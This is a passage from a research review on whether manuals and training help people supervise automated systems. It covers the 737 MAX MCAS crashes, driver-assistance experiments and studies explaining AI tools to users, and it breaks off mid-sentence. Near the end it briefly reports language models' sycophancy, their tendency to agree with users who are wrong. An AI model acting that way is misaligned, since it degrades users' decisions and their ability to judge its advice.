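Boeing was drafting a guide for the 757 and 767 to support this. Each mode would have an entry explaining why it exists, how it works, when to use it and how it can mislead a pilot. Other entries would cover particular tasks, such as an early descent, and general concepts, with links between them. The guide would combine several kinds of knowledge that the laboratory experiments had compared separately. It would also start from tasks pilots recognise, which could reduce inert knowledge. Boeing had not yet tested whether the guide improved performance.

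### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the original version of MCAS worked. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps fully retracted. It pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too high an angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose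 down again. Because it relied on a single sensor, a faulty reading could set off this cycle repeatedly.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of an imminent stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the nose down. They countered it with the trim switches and later extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few activations, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

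Indonesia's investigators found that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had included any information about MCAS, The Phnom Penh Post reported. Boeing may have thought pilots did not need to know that MCAS existed. Its safety analysis treated an unintended activation as a "runaway stabilizer", a fault for which pilots already had a procedure, and its simulator tests examined how pilots would respond to the stabilizer's movement, whatever the cause.

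In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and that manuals and training materials for US airlines lacked information about the system as a result. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.

### Whether the known procedure should have been enough

The runaway stabilizer procedure tells pilots to hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, set two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, and trim the aircraft by hand. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the fault from the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls, and act immediately. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

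The best evidence for Boeing's view comes from the day before the Lion Air crash. A different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault and landed safely, although their manual did not mention MCAS either. The captain set the switches to cutout, set them back to normal, found that the problem returned, and cut the motor out again. However, an off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit had helped disable the system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

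The NTSB's main objection was that Boeing had tested an easier problem than the one the crews faced. In the simulator, Boeing made the stabilizer move as MCAS would have moved it but did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not have to deal with a shaking control column or disagreeing instruments. In the real flights, the crews faced several competing alerts that pointed to different checklists, and they had no tool showing which action was most urgent. The NTSB cited research showing that competing alerts can narrow people's attention and delay their response.

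Indonesia's investigators also criticised Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The investigators thought the assumptions were wrong partly because MCAS activated repeatedly. Each time the pilots used the trim switches, they interrupted the stabiliser's movement, so they may not have recognised it as a runaway.

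An explanation of MCAS could have helped the Lion Air crew recognize that a single faulty sensor was causing the shaking column, the disagreeing instruments and the nose-down movements, which would have made the alerts easier to interpret. They could also have learned that MCAS does not operate with the flaps extended. They had the flaps out for almost two minutes, and might have left them out if they had known this. But they might not have remembered it in time, since many of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied failed to apply what they knew about the automatic throttle.

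### What changed after the accidents

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the 737 MAX flight manual. The addition described how the aircraft could behave with a faulty sensor, including repeated nose-down movements. It also told pilots to follow the runaway stabilizer procedure and stressed that they should leave the stabilizer trim switches at cutout for the rest of the flight.

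Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had the same kind of sensor fault. The crew discussed the cutout switches shortly after the second nose-down movement, and the flight data indicate that they used them. By then the aircraft was out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim moved briefly at the pilots' command, so the switches were probably no longer at cutout. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

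The second crash is evidence that documentation alone is not enough. The crew apparently identified the right switches, but then had to control an aircraft that was physically hard to fly. The crash does not show that the additional instructions were useless, because the NTSB does not establish what the crew had learned from them, and using the switches earlier might have left the aircraft easier to control.

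The three flights differed in too many ways to show how much the missing information contributed. The crews were different, one had an extra pilot, and the sensor error on the Ethiopian flight was about 59 degrees instead of 20. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* lists the contributing factors named by the Indonesian investigators: mechanical and design problems, missing documentation, cockpit alerts and distractions, and deficiencies in the crew's communication and manual control. Investigators can reconstruct what the pilots did and what their manual contained, but they cannot test whether a better manual would have changed the outcome. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the agency's recommendations did not analyse the actions of the accident pilots.

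Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a faulty reading, and never moves the stabilizer so far that pilots can't counteract it with the control column. Boeing also said it was updating its manuals and training to give every pilot the information they needed. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it required pilots to complete simulator training first. Because these changes were made together, the aircraft's later safety record doesn't show how much the better documentation helped.

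### What regulators ask airlines to teach

According to Sarter's summary of advisory circular 120-123, on flight path management, the FAA has recommended since 2022 that airlines help pilots develop proper mental models of their automated systems and compare what they observe with what they expect from those models. The circular also recommends that pilots check the mode labels and instruments especially carefully around a change to the flight path. Training should cover common monitoring errors, surprises from the automation, and when the monitoring pilot should take over.

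Before the circular came out, Sarter held focus groups with 12 aviation professionals, including airline pilots, instructors and flight deck designers. One participant complained that pilots learned "a sequence of button pushes" instead of the functions behind them, and so did not know where to look next. Several said that airlines with little money for training taught only what regulators required. Twelve people are too few to represent the industry, but their complaint closely matches what Mumaw said more than 20 years earlier.

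The groups also warned against turning monitoring into another procedure. Some airlines require pilots to call out every mode change, and participants said crews who do this for hours stop thinking about the words. One participant thought callouts were still an excellent exercise during training, when pilots also discuss what each mode means.

Sarter found that existing guidance on monitoring generally described the desired results without saying how to achieve them. An airline that wants pilots to have a proper mental model still has to decide which facts about the automation to teach. Boeing's draft guide from 2000 was more specific, since it required the writer to explain how each mode could lead a pilot into error.

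## Experiments with manuals and training for driver-assistance systems

Airlines have to train their pilots, but car buyers can use automation that needs supervising without reading the manual. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, points out that drivers aren't required to have any training to use these systems, although by 2021 manufacturers offered adaptive cruise control on 92% of new models in the United States. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver chooses and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Partial automation also steers to keep the car in its lane, but the driver must still watch the road and take over whenever the system can't handle a situation.

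Researchers can randomly assign drivers to get different descriptions of the same car, which they have rarely done with pilots. These experiments therefore test more directly which documentation helps a supervisor, at least one who starts with no knowledge of the system.

### One cruise control, three descriptions

Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave three groups of 17 drivers different descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control. The correct description included the situations the system could not handle, the idealised one left them out, and the third added problems that never occurred. All the drivers then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. Beggiato also reports the experiment in the dissertation *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*.

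Participants also worked on a distracting visual task during the drives. Beggiato and Krems recorded how often people completed it, assuming that a driver who expects trouble will put the task aside.

| Description | Trust over the three drives | Caution where the system might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Put the task aside before problems arose |
| Idealised | Fell steadily | Put the task aside only after meeting a problem |
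| With problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose | Became less cautious from the second drive |

Beggiato and Krems measured the groups' mental models with a questionnaire and found that all of them moved towards the correct description. Drivers given the idealised description learned about the problems only after the system had surprised them. In the simulator this reduced their trust in the system somewhat, but a driver first surprised on a motorway could crash.

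Beggiato concluded that more information is better in the long run, because unnecessary warnings lowered trust only at first. This is a good argument if the aim is trust in the system. But a supervisor should trust the system only as much as it deserves, so drivers whose trust fell after several unexpected failures may have been supervising it better than before.

The drivers who had read about problems that never occurred tended to drop them from their mental models. They were right to do so in the simulator, where those problems didn't exist. But a driver can't distinguish a limitation that doesn't exist from one that hasn't come up yet, and real manuals list many limitations that most owners will rarely encounter.

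Beggiato, Krems and two colleagues found that drivers' knowledge faded in the same way on real roads in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015). Fifteen drivers new to adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times in two months. Trust and learning levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours of driving. Limitations that the drivers had read about but did not experience tended to disappear from their mental models. Beggiato recommended that cars periodically remind drivers of these limitations on the dashboard display.

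Owning a car with a driver-assistance system does not seem to teach drivers its limits. In a survey of drivers in the United States and Canada, DeGuzman found that owners of cars with adaptive cruise control knew no more about its limits than people who had never used it. Owners were also more likely to say that it could handle whatever situation a question described. More than a third of people who owned cars with lane keeping wrongly believed it would steer to avoid a collision. The survey can't show whether owners had forgotten the manual or never read it, but driving gave them few chances to learn. In a survey of Tesla Autopilot users that DeGuzman cites, 62% had experienced unexpected behaviour at least once, but only 14% had experienced it more than once.

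### What a name suggests

Singer and Jenness (2020) tested the effect of a system's name and description for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research body founded by the American Automobile Association. According to DeGuzman's summary, some drivers learned about a system called "AutonoDrive" from material that described its abilities optimistically, while others learned about "DriveAssist" from more realistic material. Both versions included the system's limitations.

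The AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe that the system could handle situations beyond its abilities. When they drove the car, they also spent more time with their hands off the wheel. Singer and Jenness changed the name and the tone together, so the effect of the name can't be separated from the effect of the tone. Still, the result shows that drivers can overestimate a system even after reading about its limitations.

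Körber and colleagues (2018) found much the same in a simulator. Drivers whose training made takeovers seem rare and unimportant trusted the automation more and took longer to take over when a stationary vehicle blocked the road.

Singer and Jenness also compared a written manual, a video and a demonstration on the road. Drivers rated the demonstration the most useful, but it did not clearly improve their knowledge of the system's limitations. Drivers who had the demonstration then spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals than the other groups did. A company that chose its training based on customer ratings could therefore pick the version that leaves drivers least ready to intervene.

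### A manual against a tutorial

*User Education in Automated Driving* (Forster, Hergeth and colleagues, 2019) compared a manual with an interactive tutorial in a driving-simulator study of 24 BMW employees. The simulated car had partial automation and a more capable system that let drivers stop watching the road until it prompted them to take over. Drivers could switch on the more capable system only where it was available, and only if the car was travelling below 130 km/h and was well within its lane.

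All 24 participants read a general description of the two systems. Eight of them then read a four-page manual in BMW's usual style. Another eight took a tutorial with seven multiple-choice questions about which buttons to press, which explained every wrong answer. Neither the manual nor the tutorial took more than ten minutes. During a 20-minute drive, the experimenter asked participants to switch between systems and rated each attempt from 1 (quick and correct) to 5 (needed help).

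| Switch | General description only | Manual | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| From driving by hand to partial automation | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| From driving by hand to the more capable system | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| From partial automation to the more capable system | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| From the more capable system to partial automation | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Either kind of instruction made it much easier to turn on partial automation. Neither helped people switch down from the more capable system.

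People mostly did best on the parts of the questionnaire that their material had emphasised. One of the tutorial's seven questions was about lane position, and the tutorial group was the most certain that the more capable system depends on it (6.0 out of 7, against 5.0 for the manual group and 3.5 for the others). The manual group was the most certain that this system is unavailable on some stretches of road.

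Each group had only eight people, so the differences between the manual and the tutorial may not replicate. The task also covered only part of a supervisor's job. Learning which button works in which state could prevent mode errors like the pilots', but participants did not have to notice that the automation was failing.

Other comparisons of formats have produced conflicting results for text. Pradhan, Hungund and colleagues (2022) tested a user manual and a visual training programme against a sham programme. The manual and the visual programme both improved knowledge of adaptive cruise control and awareness of what the system was doing during a simulated drive, but the manual improved knowledge more. Chen, Guo and Ebnali (2023), in *Is text-based user manual enough?*, found that people who had read a written guide scored lower on strategic knowledge than those who had used a video or an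 interactive guide, and lower on procedural knowledge than the video group.

The video group did better than the written group on both kinds of knowledge, but Chen and colleagues single out the interactive guide for improving takeovers. This fits the results from process plants, where practice in using knowledge seemed to matter as well as the knowledge itself. In a simulator study with 65 drivers, Feinauer likewise found that instruction with game-like elements improved mental models and reliance behaviour.

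### Explaining the sensors

A manual could also explain how the car senses the road, so that drivers can work out when it will fail. In *Should I take over?* (2019), Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues tested this with people who had never used driver-assistance systems. Some learned how the sensors work and how far they reach, and others learned nothing about the system. According to DeGuzman, the groups did not differ significantly in how well they decided when to take over, probably because people found it hard to remember the information and apply it in fast-changing traffic.

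On the phaser panel, by contrast, structural knowledge helped a great deal. Kieras's participants could take as long as they liked, and the diagram connected each part to a switch or a light. A driver who knows a sensor's range still has to judge, at speed, whether a car cutting in has entered that range and whether enough distance remains to brake. Boelhouwer and colleagues' result is a good reason to expect little benefit from a page about radar, though it does not show that structural knowledge is useless to drivers.

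### Forty-one limitations or two crashes

In *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) compared two videos about adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, which are advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). Both videos lasted about eight minutes and began by explaining what the systems do and what their sensors cover.

One video then went through 41 situations in which the systems may not work, with a picture for each. The other showed only two: a slower car cutting in, and a stretch of road with missing lane markings. It played each situation twice, once with a driver who is looking at a phone and crashes, and once with a driver who is watching the road and takes over in time.

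Sixty-two Canadian drivers took part by video call. Half of them had used both systems at least five times. Before and after the training, they watched 16 dashcam clips and described what they would do if they were using the systems. Half the clips required them to take over. Sixty of the drivers repeated the test at least four weeks later.

After watching either video, people new to the systems were better at distinguishing the clips that required a takeover from those that didn't, and the improvement lasted until the follow-up. Experienced users did not improve significantly. The choice of video made no measurable difference to this ability.

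Even on a test of limitations, people who had just watched the list of 41 were no better at telling situations in which the systems fail from those in which they work. They were more likely to answer that the systems would fail, whether or not this was true, and to say they would take over when they didn't need to. The list seems to have made them generally wary, but by the follow-up the two groups no longer differed in this respect.

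The list also put some people off. Among newcomers who had seen it, 44% were less interested in using the systems than before, compared with 13% in each of the other groups, although the link between video type and interest was not statistically significant. Fifteen people in the list group complained of too many limitations, and one said there were "just too many negative possibilities". In Beggiato and Krems's experiment, excessive warnings did no lasting harm to trust, but participants had to keep driving with the system, whereas a customer who is put off at the start may never find out that it usually works.

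More worryingly, two newcomers said that the list would make them more comfortable doing something else at the wheel, because they now knew where the systems fail and could relax everywhere else. Only two people said this, but any list of failures can lead a reader to assume that everything missing from it is safe.

### Testing the videos at the wheel

DeGuzman then showed modified versions of the videos to drivers in a simulator. Of the 40 participants, 13 saw one video, 13 saw the other, and 14 saw neither. All of them drove with an attention monitor designed to show a warning when they had looked away from the road for three seconds and to beep after four. They also had a distracting task on a screen beside them. Each participant encountered eight events, and in half of them the cruise control could not brake hard enough to avoid a collision.

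Before any sign of trouble, drivers who had seen the reminder of their responsibility made 75% fewer glances of three seconds or longer at the distracting task than drivers with no training, and 65% fewer than drivers who had seen the list. Training therefore had a benefit beyond that of the attention monitor, but only when it focused on the driver's role.

The effect on takeovers is less clear. In the thesis, the responsibility group took over earlier than both other groups. In the journal version, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), DeGuzman and colleagues confirm the result on long glances, but report that both the responsibility group and drivers with no training took over faster than those who had seen the list. Drivers given the reminder took over sooner than those given the list in both versions, but it is uncertain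 whether the reminder speeds people up or the list slows them down.

Earlier takeovers did not measurably improve safety either. In the thesis, training had no significant effect on whether drivers took over or on how close they came to the vehicle ahead. There were only 16 collisions in the simulator, too few to compare the groups.

The videos differed in more than the number of limitations. The responsibility video showed crashes and the driver's face, and five people in the earlier study said it was helpful to see the consequences of not paying attention. Its success may come from these vivid examples rather than from leaving out the other limitations. A third video with both the crashes and the full list would have helped separate the two explanations.

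### Knowing a limitation and acting on it

DeGuzman describes a test-track experiment in which Victor and colleagues (2018) gave drivers classroom training on the limitations of partial automation. The car also reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Still, 30% failed to avoid a stationary inflatable car in their lane. Many of these drivers said in interviews afterwards that they had trusted or expected the system to deal with it.

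This is strong evidence that drivers can receive the relevant information and still not use it. It also counts against relying on reminders alone, since these drivers had received both kinds of advice. Drivers need to watch the road, but when they see an obstacle, they also need to realise that the car will not stop.

Knowing about a particular limitation can help drivers take over sooner. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied 26 drivers in a simulator. Those who knew that the system does not react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they met one. Trust made no difference to the reaction. However, the researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so the better-informed drivers may also have been more careful.

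Training based on a manual can improve both what drivers know about adaptive cruise control and how quickly they take over from it. In a 2022 study of longer-term experience with driver assistance, published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Carney, Gaspar and Horrey compared newcomers, some of whom received this training, with people who had owned a car with adaptive cruise control for six months. The trained newcomers knew the most and took over fastest in a simulator, followed by the owners and then the untrained newcomers. It is less clear how long the benefit would last, because drivers quickly forget limitations they don't encounter.

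A long list is also hard to use in the time available. In three of the four kinds of event in DeGuzman's simulator, about 10 to 13 seconds passed between the first sign of trouble and the point where the event became unmistakable. In that time, the driver has to notice the sign, remember the limitation that applies, judge whether the car can still handle the situation, and act. A list helps with only some of these steps, and it doesn't help a driver who is looking at a phone.

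Drivers could use the description in Beggiato and Krems's experiment more easily because they met the problems within a single 56 km drive. In ordinary driving, by contrast, only three of the 25 people in DeGuzman and Donmez's study who used the systems between the training and the follow-up reported meeting a limitation. Drivers may also be unable to anticipate some limitations, such as a dirty sensor.

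Manufacturers may still have to print the full list for legal reasons. Training would probably work better with a clear account of the driver's responsibility and a few limitations that are common, dangerous and visible in advance, followed by later reminders. None of these experiments tested that combination. Czupi and Shi (2025), at Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, studied two possible components, meaningful system names and written reminders of the driver's responsibility, in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*.

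### What short simulator drives leave out

DeGuzman's participants encountered an event about every three minutes, and each experimental drive lasted less than seven minutes. They had also just completed a practice drive with two sudden hazards, so they knew that the cruise control had limits. If they hit another vehicle, the simulator gave no crash sound or other feedback. A real driver may go months without a system failure, which makes it harder to stay alert and gives a false belief more time to become established.

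Habits also take longer to develop than most of these experiments last. In a study of everyday driving that DeGuzman cites, people were five times as likely to browse on their phones when adaptive cruise control and lane keeping were both active as when neither was. An eight-minute video reduced long glances at a screen later in the same session, while an attention monitor was running. To prevent the crashes that worry investigators, that effect would have to persist after months of uneventful commuting.

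## Experiments that explain to users how an AI system works

Drivers who had learned how a car's sensors work were no better at deciding when to take over. AI users are still often advised to learn how the models work. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), for example, suggests teaching users how AI systems work, what they can do and where they fall short, so that users can better decide when to rely on the output. The first of these is structural knowledge, and the other two describe the system's behaviour. Researchers have tested the structural part by explaining how an AI system works to some users and not to others.

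### Teaching people how a music recommender works

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, gave 62 people an internet radio that chose songs from a library of more than 36,000. Listeners could correct its choices by rating songs, by telling it to prefer or avoid descriptions such as "garage rock", or by ruling out categories such as everything from the 1980s. Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on these controls. Thirty of them then had another 15 minutes on how the recommender worked. They learned, for instance, that it finds similar artists by comparing the words people use to describe them, and that unusual words count for more.

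A listener who knows this can see that "Merseybeat" will steer the station better than "oldies". This information is worth explaining by Kieras's standard, because the user can infer from it what to do.

Participants took a six-question test of their understanding before they used the radio and again on the fifth day. The group that had been taught how the radio worked scored higher both times. Neither group's scores changed significantly between the tests, so people did not learn how the radio worked by using it. The untaught group's average confidence in their understanding nevertheless rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about level with the taught group's 5.3. Sarter and Woods had found similar overconfidence among pilots.

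The explanation did not make people measurably more satisfied with the playlists (p = 0.129). Kulesza and colleagues argued for explaining how the radio worked mainly because the people whose test scores improved most over the five days were more likely to feel that adjusting it had been worth the effort. But improvement in test scores explained only 7% of the variation in those ratings, and people who got on well with the radio may have paid more attention to how it responded.

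Learning how the system worked may have made people more confident with computers in general. Confidence rose for 22 of the 30 people in the taught group and 16 of the 32 in the other group. The researchers reported a significant result because they compared the taught group with an even split. A direct comparison of the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.06.

In a follow-up, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues asked how much of a music recommender to explain, and how accurately. They called an explanation "sound" if each part describes the system truthfully, and "complete" if it covers the whole system. Their recommender found 15 listeners with similar taste and used them to choose artists. It then picked songs by a vote among 100 decision trees, each testing features such as tempo and loudness.

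Seventeen people listened to up to eight songs, with paper sheets explaining why the system chose each one. The soundest sheets showed a sample of the system's real decision trees, while the least sound gave a single feature, such as danceability, as the only reason. The most complete set included a diagram of the entire process.

People given a sound and complete explanation had three of the four highest scores for understanding. Those given a sound but incomplete explanation had some of the lowest scores, and Kulesza and colleagues thought the complicated decision trees had taken up most of these participants' attention. Participants placed the least trust in the complete but oversimplified explanation. One participant could not see why the computer kept using loudness and ignoring everything else.

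Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although they all had a full list of the features it used.

These results are only suggestive, because each group had just four or five people. Neither experiment tested oversight, since a playlist has no correct answer. A listener knows at once when the recommender has picked a song they dislike, but a supervisor may have to notice a mistake that looks acceptable.

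### Seeing inside a model that predicts prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied a model that sometimes made a large mistake. In four experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. One version used only two features:

> predicted price = a constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

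Another version used eight features. Some participants were shown the formula, and others saw only its predictions. The researchers mostly chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so that only the presentation differed.

They also included apartments designed to make the model's predictions wrong. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high.

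In the first experiment, people who could see the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's prices. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version, although most people would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but people who estimated its price without a model gave lower figures.

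| Experiment | People | Set-up | Did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting the large error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People no longer had to guess the model's prediction | Yes |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | The same, with a message that the layout was unusual | No significant difference |

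In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who saw the formula guessed high, which might have raised their own estimates. But the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which dropped this step. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd layout. The warning's success fits this explanation, but a message pointing to the bedrooms and bathrooms would probably help regardless of what caused the mistake.

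The researchers did find the fault from the formula. They used the weights to work out where the model would go wrong, and designed the three-bathroom apartment accordingly. They had time to search for a weakness, while participants had to price one apartment after another. This suggests that explaining how a model works is more useful to someone who looks for failures in advance and then warns the users. The users would receive a behaviour description, which they could apply without understanding the formula.

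### A writing assistant with planted errors

Users could not follow a language model's formula, so an explanation of how the model works has to be much more general. In *From Use to Oversight*, Shalaleh Rismani and four colleagues tested such an explanation on 48 people who had little experience with AI writing tools.

Participants had 15 minutes, or 20 if they asked, to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When they pressed Tab, an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct offered up to five ways to continue the text. They could also type instructions to steer the suggestions. The researchers programmed the assistant to put a grammar or spelling mistake into two of every five suggestions.

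Before writing, 24 people watched a video on how to use the assistant. The other 24 watched a longer version that also explained how it worked. This second group learned that a language model generates a set of likely continuations, that the software filters these before showing them, and that the text and instructions already on the page affect the result. The researchers expected the second group to steer the assistant more deliberately and write letters with fewer errors.

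The longer video did teach people how the assistant works. Afterwards, 79% of those who had seen it knew that the software filters the suggestions, compared with 21% of the others. But their letters contained more errors. The researchers counted the corrections suggested by Grammarly, a commercial writing checker, relative to each letter's length. The groups' averages differed by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67). If letters varied about as much in both groups, that is roughly two more corrections in a 300-word letter.

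| Measure | Usage video | Usage and workings video | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the assistant (out of 7) | 5.2 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| Suggestions accepted per request | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of accepted suggestions with an error | 14.6% | 22.6% | 0.084 |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 1,000 words | 6 | 11 | 0.015 |
| Share of the letter that people wrote themselves | 61% | 58% | 0.61 |
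| Ease of use (out of 5) | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.044 |

Both groups screened the suggestions to some extent. Since 40% of the suggestions contained an error, someone who chose without reading would have accepted faulty ones about 40% of the time. Most participants said in interviews that they had noticed mistakes. Some avoided the faulty suggestions, and others accepted them and corrected them afterwards. The researchers rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone, and found no significant difference between the groups.

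### How firm the result is

The researchers predicted that people who knew the workings would make fewer errors, and they used a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Those people made more errors instead, with t(46) = 2.316. A one-sided test of the prediction gives a p-value of about 0.99, so the data give it no support. Researchers can't reverse the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the results. A two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, gives a p-value of about 0.025.

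That is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers compared the groups on nine measures of behaviour and letter quality. If explaining how the system works affected none of them, and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be about 20%.

A pilot study of eight people had the opposite result. Among those who had learned how the system worked, 11% of the suggestions they accepted contained errors, compared with 22% for the others. A pilot this small can't establish anything, but the researchers used it to calculate the main study's sample size. The reversal suggests that the measure varies a great deal between small groups.

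The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory. The researchers did it to understand why the letters had more errors, and they did not correct for testing several measures. The analysis supports their explanation but does not independently confirm it, because it uses the same people and many of the same mistakes.

A bigger problem is that the groups differed in their command of English. Two-thirds of the people who saw only the usage video were native speakers, compared with 42% of the others. Grammarly counts every mistake in a letter, including those in the text participants wrote themselves, which was about 60% of the total. People writing in a second language might make more mistakes of their own and also miss more of the planted ones.

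When the researchers adjusted for native language, the difference in faulty suggestions accepted per word was no longer significant (p = 0.073), perhaps partly because they switched to a different statistical test. The difference in the share of accepted suggestions with an error was not significant before or after the adjustment (p = 0.132 after). The researchers report no such adjustment for the Grammarly result, where participants' own mistakes matter most.

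The videos also differed in length. The usage video ran for 3 minutes 58 seconds and the longer one for 8 minutes 54 seconds, so people who learned the workings may have been more tired or bored when they started writing. In the quiz after the video, 21% of them wrongly agreed that the assistant "does not rely on AI", while nobody in the other group did. The researchers suspect that these people overlooked the "not", perhaps partly because their video was longer. If so, they could also have missed misspelled words through inattention. Showing the other group an unrelated five-minute film would have ruled this out, much as Sauer and colleagues had their comparison group listen to a talk about selecting astronauts.

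The experiment is fairly good evidence that explaining how the system worked did not make people much better at catching these errors, unless the language imbalance hid a benefit. It is only weak evidence that the explanation made them worse.

The researchers suggest that people who understood the assistant may have trusted it too much. This is possible, but they did not measure trust directly. People who had learned how the assistant worked found it easier to use, although the difference did not meet the stricter threshold the researchers had set for their survey questions. When asked whether the suggestions were free of errors, both groups mostly disagreed, with average ratings of 1.7 and 2.1 out of 5, so few participants can have believed that the assistant made no mistakes.

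### Why knowing the workings did not help

Readers cannot tell which sentence is wrong just from knowing how a language model generates text. The video's explanation applied equally to good and faulty suggestions, so participants could find a misspelled word only by reading the suggestion carefully and knowing the correct spelling. On the phaser panel, by contrast, people who knew how its parts were connected could tell from an unlit lamp which part had failed and which switch to try next.

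The explanation also had little to do with the cause of the errors, whereas the price formula contained the cause of its mistake. The assistant produced the errors in an additional step, by prompting the model to rewrite two of the suggestions with a mistake in each. Explaining this step would have revealed that the errors were deliberate. A model that continues text in a likely way seldom misspells words, so understanding the video gave people, if anything, a reason to expect correct spelling.

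A better test of structural knowledge would use errors that result from how the assistant works. The assistant in this experiment could see only what was on the page, not the applicant's employment history, so a suggestion that mentioned five years in retail would be a guess unless the applicant had already written about it. Someone who understood this could infer from the explanation, as Kieras and Bovair required, that they should check every date, employer and qualification in the suggestions. Unsupported claims would also be more realistic errors, because current models can still make them but make few spelling mistakes.

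Explaining how an assistant works may help users more in directing it than in checking it. People who had seen the longer video tended to write fuller instructions, such as a request to emphasise their roles in higher education and mental health, while the others more often typed brief cues like "highlight digital skills". The difference was only a handful of cases, but it resembles the advantage of knowing that "Merseybeat" steers a radio station better than "oldies".

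Participants attributed their sense of control to the assistant's features. They liked choosing when to ask for suggestions and being able to reject or edit them. The researchers concluded that designers should focus on features that help people judge the quality of a suggestion. Their experiment did not compare features, so this recommendation still needs testing.

Broader lessons about AI have had mixed results. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people about AI and prompt writing to counter language models' tendency to agree with users who are wrong. After the lesson, the model was less likely to repeat a user's incorrect ranking directly. But its advice still reflected users' errors, which made both the advice and the users' final answers worse.

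*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson on AI improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites Puppart and Aru, who found that a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. Such lessons usually combine facts about the technology with advice on using it, so it is hard to attribute an effect to either one.

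### Displays of a model's reasoning and internal signals

If a general explanation cannot help users identify which output is wrong, a display tied to a particular input or output might. Interpretability researchers build tools that show what happens inside a model as it runs, mostly for specialists. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes one built for ordinary people designing an emotional-support chatbot.

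A user of this tool writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's character. Before the conversation starts, a circular diagram shows how strongly the chatbot is likely to display traits such as empathy, toxicity or sycophancy. The researchers calculated these scores from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text:

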